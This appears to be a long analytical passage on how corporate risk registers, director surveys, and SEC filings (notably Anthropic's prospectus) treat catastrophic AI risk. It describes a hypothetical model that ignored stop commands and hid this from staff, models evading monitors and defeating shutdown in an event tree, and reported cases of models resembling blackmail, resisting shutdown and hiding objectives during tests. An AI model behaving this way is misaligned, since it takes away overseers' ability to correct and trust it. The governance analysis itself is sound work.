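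If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the average expert saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 of the 24 risks. With practical safeguards in place, the average expert still put the chance above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for five of them: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

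Without new safeguards, "dangerous capabilities" scored highest, at 21.5%. This category covers systems with abilities such as deceiving people, designing weapons and spreading copies of themselves, which might cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned aims or failure. "Competitive dynamics", in which a race leads developers to release unsafe systems, scored 16.6%. Neither is among the six risks in NACD's 2023 guide.

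These figures are not estimates of the chance of human extinction. The same label covers a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion, which would be enormous but which the world would recover from. Unemployment and environmental harm are among the top five, which suggests that many experts had costly, gradual damage in mind. Saeri and colleagues cite a separate estimate for extinction from AI, an earlier forecasting tournament that put it at roughly 3% this century.

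The experts' estimates are also hard to combine. If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 71% (1 − 0.95²⁴). The risks are not independent, and some overlap heavily. Saeri and colleagues note, for example, that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could fall under two headings. The experts therefore probably had a lower overall chance in mind, but how much lower can't be worked out from the published averages. People who answer 24 separate questions about unlikely events may also be reluctant to give any of them a very small number. Saeri and colleagues say that the averages summarise beliefs and are not measured frequencies.

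The experts' views on who should act may be the most useful part of the study for directors. The experts gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, which supports the view that a supermarket cannot do much about the danger. They judged users of AI and the general public most vulnerable, which gives deployers a selfish reason to care about the danger, particularly in finance, which the experts ranked among the three most vulnerable sectors. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but had no influence on the results.

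Business schools have helped to spread the findings. MIT Sloan introduced them to business leaders as "a difficult management problem". In its summary, the school names misalignment with human goals as one route to mass harm, alongside weapons and concentrated power, and says that the risks are far above the levels people normally tolerate. Thompson similarly argues in the agency's pitch that the nuclear power and aviation industries would not accept risks of this size. The comparison is a fair challenge to developers, but the survey measures opinion, whereas aviation's limits are based on long records of flights and failures.

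The agency turns the comparison into things a board could ask for: independent review, stress tests before release and clear accountability. Its page conveys the scale of the danger but not how the harm would come about, which the survey outlines. A director who heard Thompson and then read the paper would know how the harm could come about, how large it could be and what to do. None of this material comes closer to being "absorbed". But the page shows only that the sessions were for sale, not that any board had bought one. It also opens with a legal argument, that directors' lawyers and risk committee will be defending whatever framework they choose for the next decade.

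The World Economic Forum has also changed its outlook since it told directors that general AI was many years off. It now has a council on artificial general intelligence, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, according to its *Network of Global Future Councils*. The council's papers are about how the world should prepare and aren't written as lessons for boards, but one from July 2026 suggests that new abilities in the most advanced AI may show up in cybersecurity before they show up in standard tests. Most large companies' boards already get regular reports on cyberattacks, and they could ask their security staff to cover new AI abilities in those reports.

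## What is lost when a catastrophic risk is entered in a company risk register?

A director who has heard about misalignment from a guide or a speaker might ask managers to add it to the company's risk register. This would be progress, since a listed risk has an owner and comes up for review. But each entry has room for only a few words and numbers, and someone has to choose them.

Suppose the safety team at an AI developer sends a memo to the chief risk officer about the company's newest model. In tests, the model sometimes kept pursuing its objective after staff told it to stop, and hid this from them. The team worries that a more capable model could do the same outside the laboratory, and that a great many people could die before anyone regained control. The risk officer turns the memo into an entry in the company's risk register.

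| Step | The safety team's memo | The entry in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A model that pursues its objective against its operators' wishes | "Unexpected AI behaviour" |
| Category | Unlike anything the company has dealt with | Operational risk |
| Likelihood | Unknown, and growing with each new model | 1 out of 5, "rare" |
| Impact | Possibly millions of deaths | 5 out of 5, "over $1 billion" |
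| Owner | The company's leaders, its rivals and governments | Head of AI safety |
| Control | Nothing that would certainly work on a much more capable model | Monitoring, access limits, shutdown procedure |
| Residual rating | Unknown | 1 × 5 = 5, green |

### Name and category

The new name keeps the idea that the model might do something nobody intended, but it leaves out the objective, which was the reason for the memo. Unlike a model that fails at random, a model that is working towards an objective might get in the way of the people repairing it, as Bostrom and Russell argued.

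The risk officer could turn to COSO to choose a category. COSO is a joint project of five accounting, finance and auditing associations that publishes a widely used framework for internal control. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) gives four examples of risks from AI agents that carry out whole tasks. An agent might apply a policy wrongly, or route work so that the same person does it and approves it. Someone might change the agent's rules without approval, or nobody might be able to explain its priorities. The safety team's concern fits none of these well. The closest phrase in the guide, "excessive agency", appears under fraud.

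COSO wrote mainly for companies that use AI and says its examples are not exhaustive, so a developer could add a category for catastrophic risk. Without one, the risk will probably go under a familiar heading. McKinsey's *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks*, based on a panel of directors and security chiefs, describes the new risks as ranging "from security and bias to operational and reputational exposure". If the model's behaviour were entered as an operational risk, it would be listed with computer failures and billing errors. Companies reasonably expect some of those every year and try to keep the number down, but that approach does not suit a failure that could be catastrophic even once.

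### Likelihood and impact

The safety team does not know the likelihood, but the risk officer has to enter a number in the register and chooses 1 because nothing like this has ever happened. That rating records the judgment that a catastrophe is unlikely in the coming year. It omits the disagreement among experts and the expectation that the chance will grow as models improve. COSO offers a sensible remedy for outdated ratings, "living risk registers" that a company updates whenever a model changes, without waiting for the annual review.

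The impact score still shows that the event would be very bad but, like NIST's sample register, measures the harm by what the company could lose. COSO likewise asks how AI could prevent an organisation from achieving its objectives. Peter Gleason, the head of NACD, suggested to Fortune (2024) that boards treat AI first as a company risk and then as an opportunity. Gleason was urging caution, but the phrase "company risk" also puts the company's losses first. The scale in this register stops at "over $1 billion", so a large fine, the company's bankruptcy and the deaths of millions would all get the top score of 5.

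Many companies then place their risks on a matrix, with likelihood on one side and impact on the other, and multiply the two scores. Here is the catastrophe beside a privacy breach, with invented numbers throughout:

| | AI catastrophe | Privacy breach |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood score | 1 | 4 |
| Impact score | 5 | 3 |
| Matrix score | 5 | 12 |
| Estimated chance per year | 0.1% | 30% |
| Loss to the company if it happens | $500 billion | $50 million |
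| Company's expected loss per year | $500 million | $15 million |

The breach scores more than twice as high as the catastrophe, although the catastrophe's expected cost to the company is 33 times as large. These figures exclude harm to outsiders, so a board that ranked risks by score would prioritise the wrong one even if it cared only about its shareholders' money.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that the matrix method itself can give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They do worst when frequent events tend to be mild and severe events rare. Cox calls them "worse than useless" for such risks, because they can lead to worse decisions than chance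 would. A register that lists frequent, comparatively mild privacy breaches alongside a rare, severe AI catastrophe fits this pattern.

Colouring the catastrophe's cell red would not fix the risk matrix, as Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. Suppose that probability and impact each run from 0 to 1 in five equal steps, and that risk is their product. The cell with the lowest probability and the highest impact then covers risks from 0 to 0.2, while the cell that is lowest on both, which is green, covers risks from 0 to 0.04. If the first cell were red, some of the risks in it would be smaller than some in the green cell.

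If red must always mean a higher risk than green, the catastrophe's cell can't be red, because some of the risks in it are as small as those in the green corner. Cox also requires that a small increase in risk not turn green directly into red, and that risks of equal size have the same colour, at least where that colour is red or green. Under these three conditions, the whole bottom row has to be green, however large the impact.

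A company can make an exception and report every risk with an impact of 5 to the board. It can also design a better scale. *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, which describes two online experiments with 2,699 people, found matrices no better than text in some cases, and easier to understand when the labels reflected steps that grow by multiplication. If each impact score stood for ten times the loss of the one before, starting with $1 million at 1, a loss of $10 billion would score 5, and harm of $100 trillion would need a score of 9. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing such scores with ranges and probability distributions. An entry of "between one in 100,000 and one in 100 a year" would at least show the board how uncertain the estimate is.

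### Owner, control and residual rating

COSO recommends that every AI tool have a named owner, with the authority to change it and responsibility for the results. Naming an owner is one of the most useful parts of a register, because the board then knows whom to question. But a company's head of AI safety cannot slow down rival developers, and may not be able to delay the company's own release. No single company's register can therefore name an owner with authority over the danger from a race between developers.

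Banks had a similar blind spot before the 2008 financial crisis. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, described it in a 2016 essay for an LSE magazine. Experts had long known that the whole financial system might fail, but they mostly assessed each bank's strength separately and assumed that sound banks made a sound system. They paid much less attention to the links created by lending between banks, and began modelling them seriously only after the crisis. *The risk management of nothing* (Power, 2009) had already criticised enterprise risk management for preserving boundaries instead of confronting such connections.

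The risk officer enters monitoring, access limits and a shutdown procedure under "control". All three are worth having, and an auditor can check that they exist. But the entry leaves out the safety team's doubt that these controls would work on a more capable model.

*The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004) described this kind of conversion long before boards discussed AI. Power argued that organisations turn difficult dangers into problems with their control systems. The British doctor Harold Shipman's murders of his patients became a problem of registering and monitoring doctors, and mad cow disease became a problem of farm management systems. Power accepted that societies have to organise to deal with risk, but warned that the resulting systems can make a danger look more controllable than it is.

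Power also distinguishes a primary risk from the secondary risk to whoever is supposed to manage it. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are wrong, and the secondary risk is a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. People who fear blame put more effort into records that will protect them. At the AI developer, a signed shutdown procedure would help the company show an investigator what precautions it took, whether or not the procedure works.

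This is an interpretation, and Power called part of the evidence for it "impressionistic". More recent evidence suggests that risk paperwork often has little effect. *COSO Releases Board Governance and ERM Guidance* (Lamb, 2026) reports that a global survey of risk professionals and interviews with executives found that risk management programmes had little influence on business decisions. COSO's new guidance is meant to change that.

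COSO also expects companies to increasingly judge AI by ranges of acceptable error, because its output varies and a pass or fail test may not be realistic. An accuracy of 99% may be fine for an agent that matches invoices. But if staff gave agents 10,000 stop commands a year and the agents obeyed 99% of them, they would fail to stop 100 times.

Once the controls are in place, the company rates the risk again to get the "residual" rating. If staff training reduces the likelihood rating of a privacy breach from 4 to 3, the score falls from 12 to 9. If better safeguards halve the chance of a catastrophe, from 0.1% to 0.05%, the score stays at 5, because the likelihood rating is already at its minimum of 1. A manager who has to show the board that spending reduced risk would therefore do better to fund the training. Cox warned that the categories in a matrix are no basis for deciding which safeguards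 to pay for.

### Whose losses count?

Estimates in dollars would correct the ranking, but they would not make the company count other people's losses. The same invented developer is worth $500 billion and has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would destroy the company and do $100 trillion of harm to everyone else. A safeguard costing $2 billion a year would halve that chance.

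| | The company alone | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $500 billion | About $100 trillion |
| Expected loss per year | $0.5 billion | About $100 billion |
| Expected saving from the safeguard | $0.25 billion | About $50 billion |
| Cost of the safeguard | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Worth buying? | No | Yes |

The company's loss stops at $500 billion because it has nothing more to lose. If the yearly chance of the catastrophe is *p*, the safeguard is worth buying for the company only if half of *p* times $500 billion is more than $2 billion, so *p* must exceed 0.8%. For society, the threshold is about 0.004%. If *p* is between those two figures, a careful company that counts only its own losses would turn down a safeguard that everyone else would want it to buy.

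The result depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If it were one in a million a year, the safeguard would not be worth its cost to society either, because it would reduce expected losses by only about $50 million. But $100 trillion is less than the world economy produces in a year, and far too low a figure for human extinction. An ordinary register has no column for these problems, for the further losses of the many shareholders who also own shares in hundreds of other companies, or for the danger to the directors' own families.

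### How the words change

The safety team's terms can also change meaning when they reach the board. In 2019, McKinsey used "existential crisis" to mean a threat to a company's survival, and the usage has lasted. McKinsey's *The AI reckoning*, from late 2025, tells directors that AI's implications "could be existential to companies". In *Boards must avoid sleepwalking into the AI era* (June 2026), Gloede wrote that those who survive will have to "adapt — or die", and offered boards a "survival guide" on behalf of KPMG.

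A company facing this sort of existential risk needs to adopt AI successfully, and perhaps quickly, while a developer facing the other sort may need to slow down. In *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI*, published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in February 2026, EY told boards to rethink their risk appetite "to account for the risk of not moving boldly enough". That may be good advice for a hesitant retailer, but an AI developer's board could use it to justify almost any release.

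In advice to boards, "alignment" usually means agreement or fit. McKinsey uses it for agreement between the board and management, and BCG used it in 2026 for AI projects that serve the business strategy. BCG starts from the fact that AI "will optimize toward whatever is set in front of it", which is close to Russell's argument, but concludes that companies should choose a few big bets that matter. It does not consider what happens when the objective is slightly wrong. *Most Boards Were Built for a Pre-AI World*, published in 2026 by the recruitment firm Boardsi, uses "misalignment" for boards that recognise AI risk but aren't set up to govern it.

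Managers used "aligned" to mean "consistent with company strategy" before the term was applied to AI, so using it that way isn't deceptive, but it can mislead. A director who asks whether the company's AI is aligned, when asking about safety, may get a truthful "yes" from a manager who means that it supports the company's strategy.

The meaning of "control" changes in a similar way. In the memo, it means that people can stop the model. In accounting, a control is a procedure, such as requiring two people to approve a payment. The appendix to COSO's February 2026 guide sets out controls for each use of AI, and COSO calls it a "capability-first checklist". Two months later, RSM Canada's *COSO aligns AI governance with internal control guidance* (2026) described generative AI risk as "an internal control challenge, not a policy discussion". A developer could have every procedure on such a checklist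 in place and still be unable to stop its model.

### What a better register could hold

Risk managers can reasonably reply to much of this that a register doesn't have to use a five-point scale or count only the company's financial losses, and that other dangerous industries have found better ways to deal with rare disasters. Campos and colleagues explain that nuclear plants and airlines use event trees, which follow what could happen after a first failure, and fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster to its possible causes. Analysts estimate how likely each step is and combine the estimates.

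The AI developer's event tree might have three steps, again with invented numbers. There is a 10% chance that a model tries to avoid shutdown in a given year, a 10% chance that monitoring misses the attempt, and a 10% chance that the shutdown procedure then fails. The chance of a catastrophe that year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

But this assumes that a model which has evaded the monitors is no better than any other at defeating the shutdown procedure. If every model that could evade the monitors could also defeat the shutdown procedure, the chance would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The $2 billion safeguard would then save the company itself $2.5 billion a year and be worth buying even if the company considered only its own losses. An entry of this kind includes the mechanism that "unexpected AI behaviour" left out. It also lets directors ask for the evidence behind each of the three estimates.

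A register can also include limits that no expected profit may override. In banking stress tests, supervisors write a scenario for a severe recession, and large banks have to show that they would still have enough capital. A bank can't pass by arguing that such a recession is unlikely. Campos and colleagues propose something similar for AI developers. To stay within its risk tolerance, a developer would choose measurable warning signs and decide in advance how well its safeguards must work once one appears. If a model became able to disable monitoring software, for example, the developer would have to show that its other safeguards stopped a set share of attempts before going any further.

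If the limit were one in 100,000 a year, the hypothetical developer's 0.1% risk would be 100 times too high, and the developer would have to act even if the safeguard lost money. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that few safeguards exist against the worst AI risks, so a developer would stay within its limit mainly by limiting its models' capabilities. A risk officer can enter that limit in a register, but only the board and the chief executive can make the company obey it.

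Ordinary controls also help, even when the register lists the risk under the wrong name. If an AI agent on the developer's research computers has no internet access, it is less likely to leak customer data and less able to copy itself elsewhere. Monitoring that would catch a dishonest employee may also catch a misaligned model. EY concluded from COSO's guide that control must cover how decisions are formed as well as their recorded outcomes, which gives companies a reason to keep evidence of what a model did before it reached a result. Power also credits well-designed checklists with saving lives in cockpits and operating theatres, and values scenarios as a way to stimulate the imagination.

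A company can therefore reduce an extreme risk without ever naming it. This is usually enough for a supermarket, but a frontier developer that judged controls only by its own losses would install only the cheap ones and leave out the $2 billion safeguard.

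## What do directors, executives and company filings say about AI risk?

Most texts for directors played down extreme AI risk or left it out, but their readers may have heard about it elsewhere. In June 2023, 42% of the chief executives polled at an online event run by Yale's Chief Executive Leadership Institute said that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. Yet until Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, directors rarely mentioned this danger when listing their worries, and companies rarely mentioned it when describing their risks to investors.

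### The Yale poll

Egan's CNN article *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* reported that 119 chief executives had answered, including the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola and Zoom. 8% said AI could destroy humanity in five years, and 34% said it could do so in ten. The remaining 58% said it could never happen and that they were "not worried". The 42% in the headline is about 50 people, of whom only about ten said five years.

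They were not a random sample of executives. Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* reports that the whole audience numbered more than 250 leaders from business, government, universities and entertainment, who had come to honour Spielberg and discuss AI. The event took place two weeks after the public statement on extinction.

The press reports paraphrase the question in different ways. Egan, like Taylor (2023) in Fortune, wrote that AI "has the potential" to destroy humanity, while Chief Executive wrote that the 42% "expected it might", which is a stronger belief. The reported answers also include no option between ten years and never for someone who feared the danger in 30 years.

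On another question, the two accounts conflict over whether most of the executives were worried. Egan reports that 42% called the potential catastrophe overstated and 58% did not. Chief Executive reports that 42% said AI could have catastrophic implications and 58% said it could not.

The accounts agree that the executives were enthusiastic about AI. Only 13% thought the opportunity was overstated. Since 42% said AI could destroy humanity, at least 29% must have said so without calling the opportunity overstated (42 − 13).

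A month earlier, between 1 and 10 May, Fortune (2023) had polled the chief executives of the Fortune 500. Very few saw technological change as a top worry, although three-quarters expected to need fewer workers within five years because of AI. The extinction statement came out between the two polls and may explain part of the difference. But the answers are compatible, since a chief executive can think that AI might destroy humanity and still worry more about a recession.

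### What directors worry about most

PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) surveyed about 600 directors of American public companies. It asked them to choose from a list up to three risks from AI that worried them most "from a board oversight perspective", and 561 answered.

| Answer | Share of directors |
|---|---|
| Risks to cybersecurity, privacy or intellectual property | 69% |
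| Heavy spending on AI with no clear return | 44% |
| Overreliance on AI that weakens people's own judgment | 35% |

Loss of control is not among these leading answers in PwC's key findings. If it was an option, no more than 35% of directors chose it. The results would not show a director who considered it the fourth most worrying risk. The top answer leads partly because it covers three different risks.

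Overreliance is the closest of the three to loss of control, because people who have stopped checking a system's work will be slow to notice when it goes wrong. A third of directors chose it, which is encouraging. But the wording describes a human failing, and a director could choose it without having heard that a system might resist correction.

Of the directors surveyed, 71% listed AI among the skills their board needed to strengthen. But 81% rated fit with the board's culture as very important in a board candidate, and only 27% said the same of specialised expertise in subjects such as AI or cybersecurity. Boards that recruit this way will continue to depend on managers and advisers to tell them what AI might do.

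AI has also become a bigger worry in other surveys. Willis' *Geopolitical and AI related risks among top concerns for directors and officers* presents the insurance broker's 2026 survey, in which climate change fell out of the top seven risks in most regions. Board Agenda's *AI and geopolitical uncertainty are top corporate fears* (2026) covers a survey of corporate affairs staff, who look after a company's reputation and its relations with government. The share who named AI as a risk to global business rose from 19% in 2024 to 44% in 2026, while the share who named climate change fell from 44% to 19%. The risk from climate change did not fall in those two years, so such answers probably depend a good deal on what is in the news.

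Respondents can also choose only from the options they are given, as in McKinsey's yearly survey. NC State (2026) asked 1,540 board members and senior executives around the world about 28 near-term risks, grouped as macroeconomic, strategic and operational. Harm to people outside the company doesn't obviously fit into any of the three groups.

### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States must file an annual report, called a 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Its "Risk Factors" section must cover the most significant risks to the company or its securities. A false or incomplete report can lead to fines, shareholder lawsuits or criminal charges, so companies write it more carefully than a press release.

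In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues at Maastricht University used software to search more than 30,000 of these reports, from over 7,000 companies and covering 2020 to 2024, for terms such as "machine learning", "chatbot" and "artificial general intelligence". They found about 50,700 distinct sentences containing them. When they checked 385 matches by hand, only two had nothing to do with AI.

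| Share of companies mentioning AI | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the report | 13% | 51% |
| In the description of the business | 12% | Nearly 25% |
| In the risk factors | 4% | 43% |

In 2020, companies were three times as likely to describe AI as part of their business as to call it a risk. By 2024, they were more likely to call it a risk, and 26% of companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in their business descriptions. The SEC had by then warned companies against exaggerating their use of AI, which may have made them more careful about what they claimed.

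To find out what the risks were, the researchers read the 2024 filings of 50 companies:

- the ten largest American technology companies by market value;
- 20 companies picked at random;
- 20 picked at random from those that had just mentioned AI as a risk for the first time and did not mention it in describing their business.

The three groups produced 495 sentences about AI. The researchers removed headings and vague remarks such as "we use AI", which left 444. Two of the researchers separately labelled each sentence as legal, competitive, reputational or societal, using more than one label where necessary. They agreed on 82% to 95.5% of the labels, depending on the category, and settled the rest by discussion.

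Legal risks were the most common, followed by competitive ones. The technology companies averaged 17 sentences on legal risk, 11 on competition, eight on harm to society and two on reputation. A typical legal risk was the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act, and a typical competitive risk was adopting AI too slowly or spending heavily to keep up. Many of the companies were worried about regulators or about having too little AI, so the tenfold rise in the number of companies mentioning AI risk does not by itself show that corporate America has become frightened of AI.

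To classify harm to society, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used MIT's list of 24 types of risk, which closely matches the list that Saeri and colleagues later put to experts. Uberti-Bona Marin's team found no company that mentioned AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human values", which is one of the types. The team also found no mention of dangerous capabilities, the type that the experts thought most likely to cause a catastrophe if nobody took new precautions.

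The most common type of harm to society was "cyberattacks, weapon development/use, and mass harm", which 27 of the 50 companies mentioned. The examples in the study are about cyberattacks. The energy technology company Baker Hughes, for instance, expected attackers to use AI against businesses like its own. Because the category combines cyberattacks with mass-casualty misuse, such as the use of an engineered pathogen, readers cannot tell from the figure whether any company had such misuse in mind.

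Fifty companies are a small sample, and a few of the other 7,000 may well have written about loss of control. The sample size matters less for the technology companies, because the researchers took the ten largest. One of these was Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had signed the statement on extinction in 2023.

The technology companies also tended to attribute harm to others, such as customers who misuse a model or suppliers who provide faulty data, and rarely wrote about their own part in building the system. Meta told investors that it might lack "insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" who use its AI. But in 2024 Meta was letting anyone download its main language models for free, so the lack of control was partly its own choice.

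Some companies were more open. Cognizant, an IT services company, wrote that new AI applications need expensive testing for security, accuracy and bias. But it presented this testing as a risk because the expense could reduce its profit margins.

Companies are only required to disclose what matters to the business or its investors. The researchers also suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from admitting the limits of their technology. The researchers want the SEC to write more specific rules, as it did for cybersecurity in 2023, and to encourage companies, especially those at the centre of AI development, to explain what they are doing about each risk.

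### Anthropic's prospectus

The major exception came on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed a prospectus with the SEC to sell shares to the public. Risk factors took up 93 of its 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk factors in its prospectus.

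The length alone means little, because a filing can be that long without mentioning existential risk. Companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) gives word counts of 69,800 for Anthropic, 15,600 for Meta when it went public, and 50,400 for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers.

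The content is more unusual, because Anthropic's risk factors include most of the argument that Russell and Bostrom made in 2014.

| The argument of 2014 | Anthropic's risk factors | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a very capable system | AI systems are taking "consequential actions with less human oversight" | ABC News |
| Its objective is slightly wrong | Harm could come from "errors in objective specification" | ABC News |
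| Resistance to correction is useful for almost any objective | Models, including Anthropic's own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist shutdown | Mills |
| Good behaviour under test is weak evidence of safety | Models have become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure their alignment | Nolan |
| The harm is very large | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | ABC News |

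Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, also picked out the risk that a misaligned model could undermine the company's coding and research or plant weaknesses in the next model. This was barely a practical problem in 2014, but Anthropic's models now write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including its safety research.

Anthropic was most direct about misuse. It stated as fact that its most capable models have shown abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons, in a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It was more cautious about extinction, writing that people inside and outside the company have "raised" concerns, which leaves open whether the company shares them. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI safety, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*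 (2026) that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it played down the danger.

The complaint is fair about the risk of extinction. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The prospectus's statement that advanced AI "could" pose such a risk without appropriate safeguards would be true even if the chance were one in a billion, so investors can't judge from it how worried to be.

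Anthropic also repeatedly described AI risks as risks to its business. It said that if its models improve faster than its safety measures, the result could be safety incidents, new regulation or a damaged reputation, any of which "could adversely affect our business". A serious incident at another developer could do the same by turning the public and governments against the whole industry. Anthropic treated even the scale of a catastrophe as an insurance problem, warning that the world's insurers together might not be able to cover one.

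Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that this focus on investors is the filing's main failing, and that AI companies need a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. That is a good idea, though Anthropic can hardly be blamed for focusing on investors in a document the law requires for them. For anyone overseeing the company, a bigger weakness is that Anthropic doesn't say in the risk factors which risk should take priority when two conflict. For example, it lists both advancing too fast for its safety measures and failing to train models as good as its competitors' as risks, and its board will have to choose between them.

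Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a technical document from two months earlier, is more useful for that choice. It sets out a chain of claims about misalignment and gives each a rough likelihood. Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. If they did, it considered a catastrophe only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It also acknowledged that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The prospectus and the report are compatible, because something very unlikely can still happen. But a director can ask for the evidence behind "very unlikely" and has much less to question in "could".

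The risks other developers report are more like those in the Maastricht study. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) mainly describes AI risks to SpaceX from new laws in the EU, California and New York, and from the "Spicy Mode" of the company's chatbot Grok, which could produce explicit images or misinformation. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported that the company could lose access to some markets because of investigations into such images. Outsiders had tried to broaden the list of risks. Encode, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, says a letter to investors shortly before the filing warned of "unpriced risks" from xAI's poor safety record.

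### Why the answers differ

One person could honestly give the same kinds of answer as the executives at Yale, PwC's directors and the companies in the Maastricht study, although the three seem to conflict. An example would be a retail chain director who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity within ten years.

| Where the director answers | What the question is about | A truthful answer |
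|---|---|---|
| A poll at a conference | Whether AI could destroy humanity | Yes |
| A survey of directors | The three AI risks that most concern a board member | Cyberattacks, wasted investment, staff who trust AI too much |
| The retailer's annual report | Significant risks to the company or its shares | New AI laws, rivals with better AI, cyberattacks |

The conference poll was about what is possible, while the survey was about priorities "from a board oversight perspective", and a retailer's board can do something about a cyberattack. The annual report is supposed to help investors decide whether to own the retailer's shares. Extinction would kill every company's shareholders, so it gives investors no reason to sell this company's shares and buy another's.

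Respondents at Yale who said that AI could destroy humanity did not have to act on their answers, which made it easy to be frank but also to exaggerate. A sentence in an annual report, by contrast, may be used in court, so lawyers prefer wording that covers many possible events and admits as little as possible. In September 2026, before Anthropic's filing became public, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* parodied this style with a warning that there was "no guarantee that the company's products will not precipitate the collapse of civilization".

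PwC's survey is probably the best guide to how boards spend their time, because directors describe their own work in it. The filings are a better guide to which dangers a company thinks it might be held responsible for. None of these sources measures exactly what directors believe.

The retailer's reason for leaving out extinction does not apply to a frontier developer. An accident far short of extinction could ruin the developer while most other companies survived, so the danger matters to investors choosing between shares. Public warnings by the developer's own leaders put more pressure on it to disclose the danger. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that both companies had published papers calling for a global slowdown in frontier AI, while releasing new flagship models and filing to sell shares within the same fortnight. If such a company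 left the danger out of its prospectus, shareholders could later claim that it had told the public more than it told them. Unfortunately, this also means that a developer whose leaders keep quiet has less reason to disclose anything.

Unlike answers to the Yale poll of executives, a prospectus also needs directors' signatures. American law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign it, so most of Anthropic's directors have put their names to the statement that AI systems might take harmful actions "independently and at scale".

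## What explains how much space extreme AI risk was given?

Most texts for directors gave extreme AI risk one sentence or none, while a few books and one prospectus covered it at length. At least five explanations are possible, and several may be true at once. Each implies a prediction that the evidence can support or weaken. The law on directors' duties may also have played a part, as may risk ratings that understate rare disasters.

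| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Relevance: most boards oversee deployers, which can do little about extinction | Developers' documents cover the risk fully |
| Doubt: authors thought the danger speculative or distant | Coverage grows as AI improves and more experts give warnings |
| Commercial interest: advisers favour risks they can sell a service for | Organisations that don't sell AI services cover the risk more fully |
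| Competition: talk of extinction would crowd out present harms | Texts that omit extinction cover present harms thoroughly |
| The way ideas travel: companies take up whatever fits what they already do | Only the parts of the warning that suit an existing department get through |

### Relevance

Supermarkets don't develop advanced AI, so a guide for their boards has an obvious reason to leave out human extinction. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The fullest treatments of extreme risk, such as Anthropic's prospectus and risk report and the framework by Campos and colleagues, come from an AI developer or are addressed to developers.

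Company filings fit this explanation less well. In the 50 annual reports that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read closely, the ten largest technology companies averaged eight sentences on harm to society, compared with four for the companies picked at random. But the technology companies also wrote about twice as much on legal and competitive risk. Harm to society made up 21% of the summed averages for all four kinds of risk in both groups (8 of 38 and 4 of 19). The match is approximate, because the averages are rounded and one sentence could count under several headings. Still, companies closer to the technology wrote more about every kind of risk without giving harm to society a larger share, and even Alphabet left out dangerous capabilities.

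### Was it right to leave extinction out of advice to ordinary companies?

There is a good case for boards giving extreme AI risk little time. An independent director has about 240 hours a year for all board work. If ten of those go to AI, an hour on extinction uses a tenth of them, and the board could spend that hour finding out what the company's AI agents have access to. The company also has very little influence over AI developers. OpenAI (2026) says that more than one million businesses have adopted its products, so losing one typical customer would not change its plans. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues assigned most of the responsibility to developers and governments.

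A warning that leads to no decision might also do little good. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. They also argue that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, and they tested messages on 1,063 people to check this. They studied the public and wanted to mobilise it, so the result may not carry over to directors. Even so, an author with only one page for AI risk could reasonably use it for more immediate harms.

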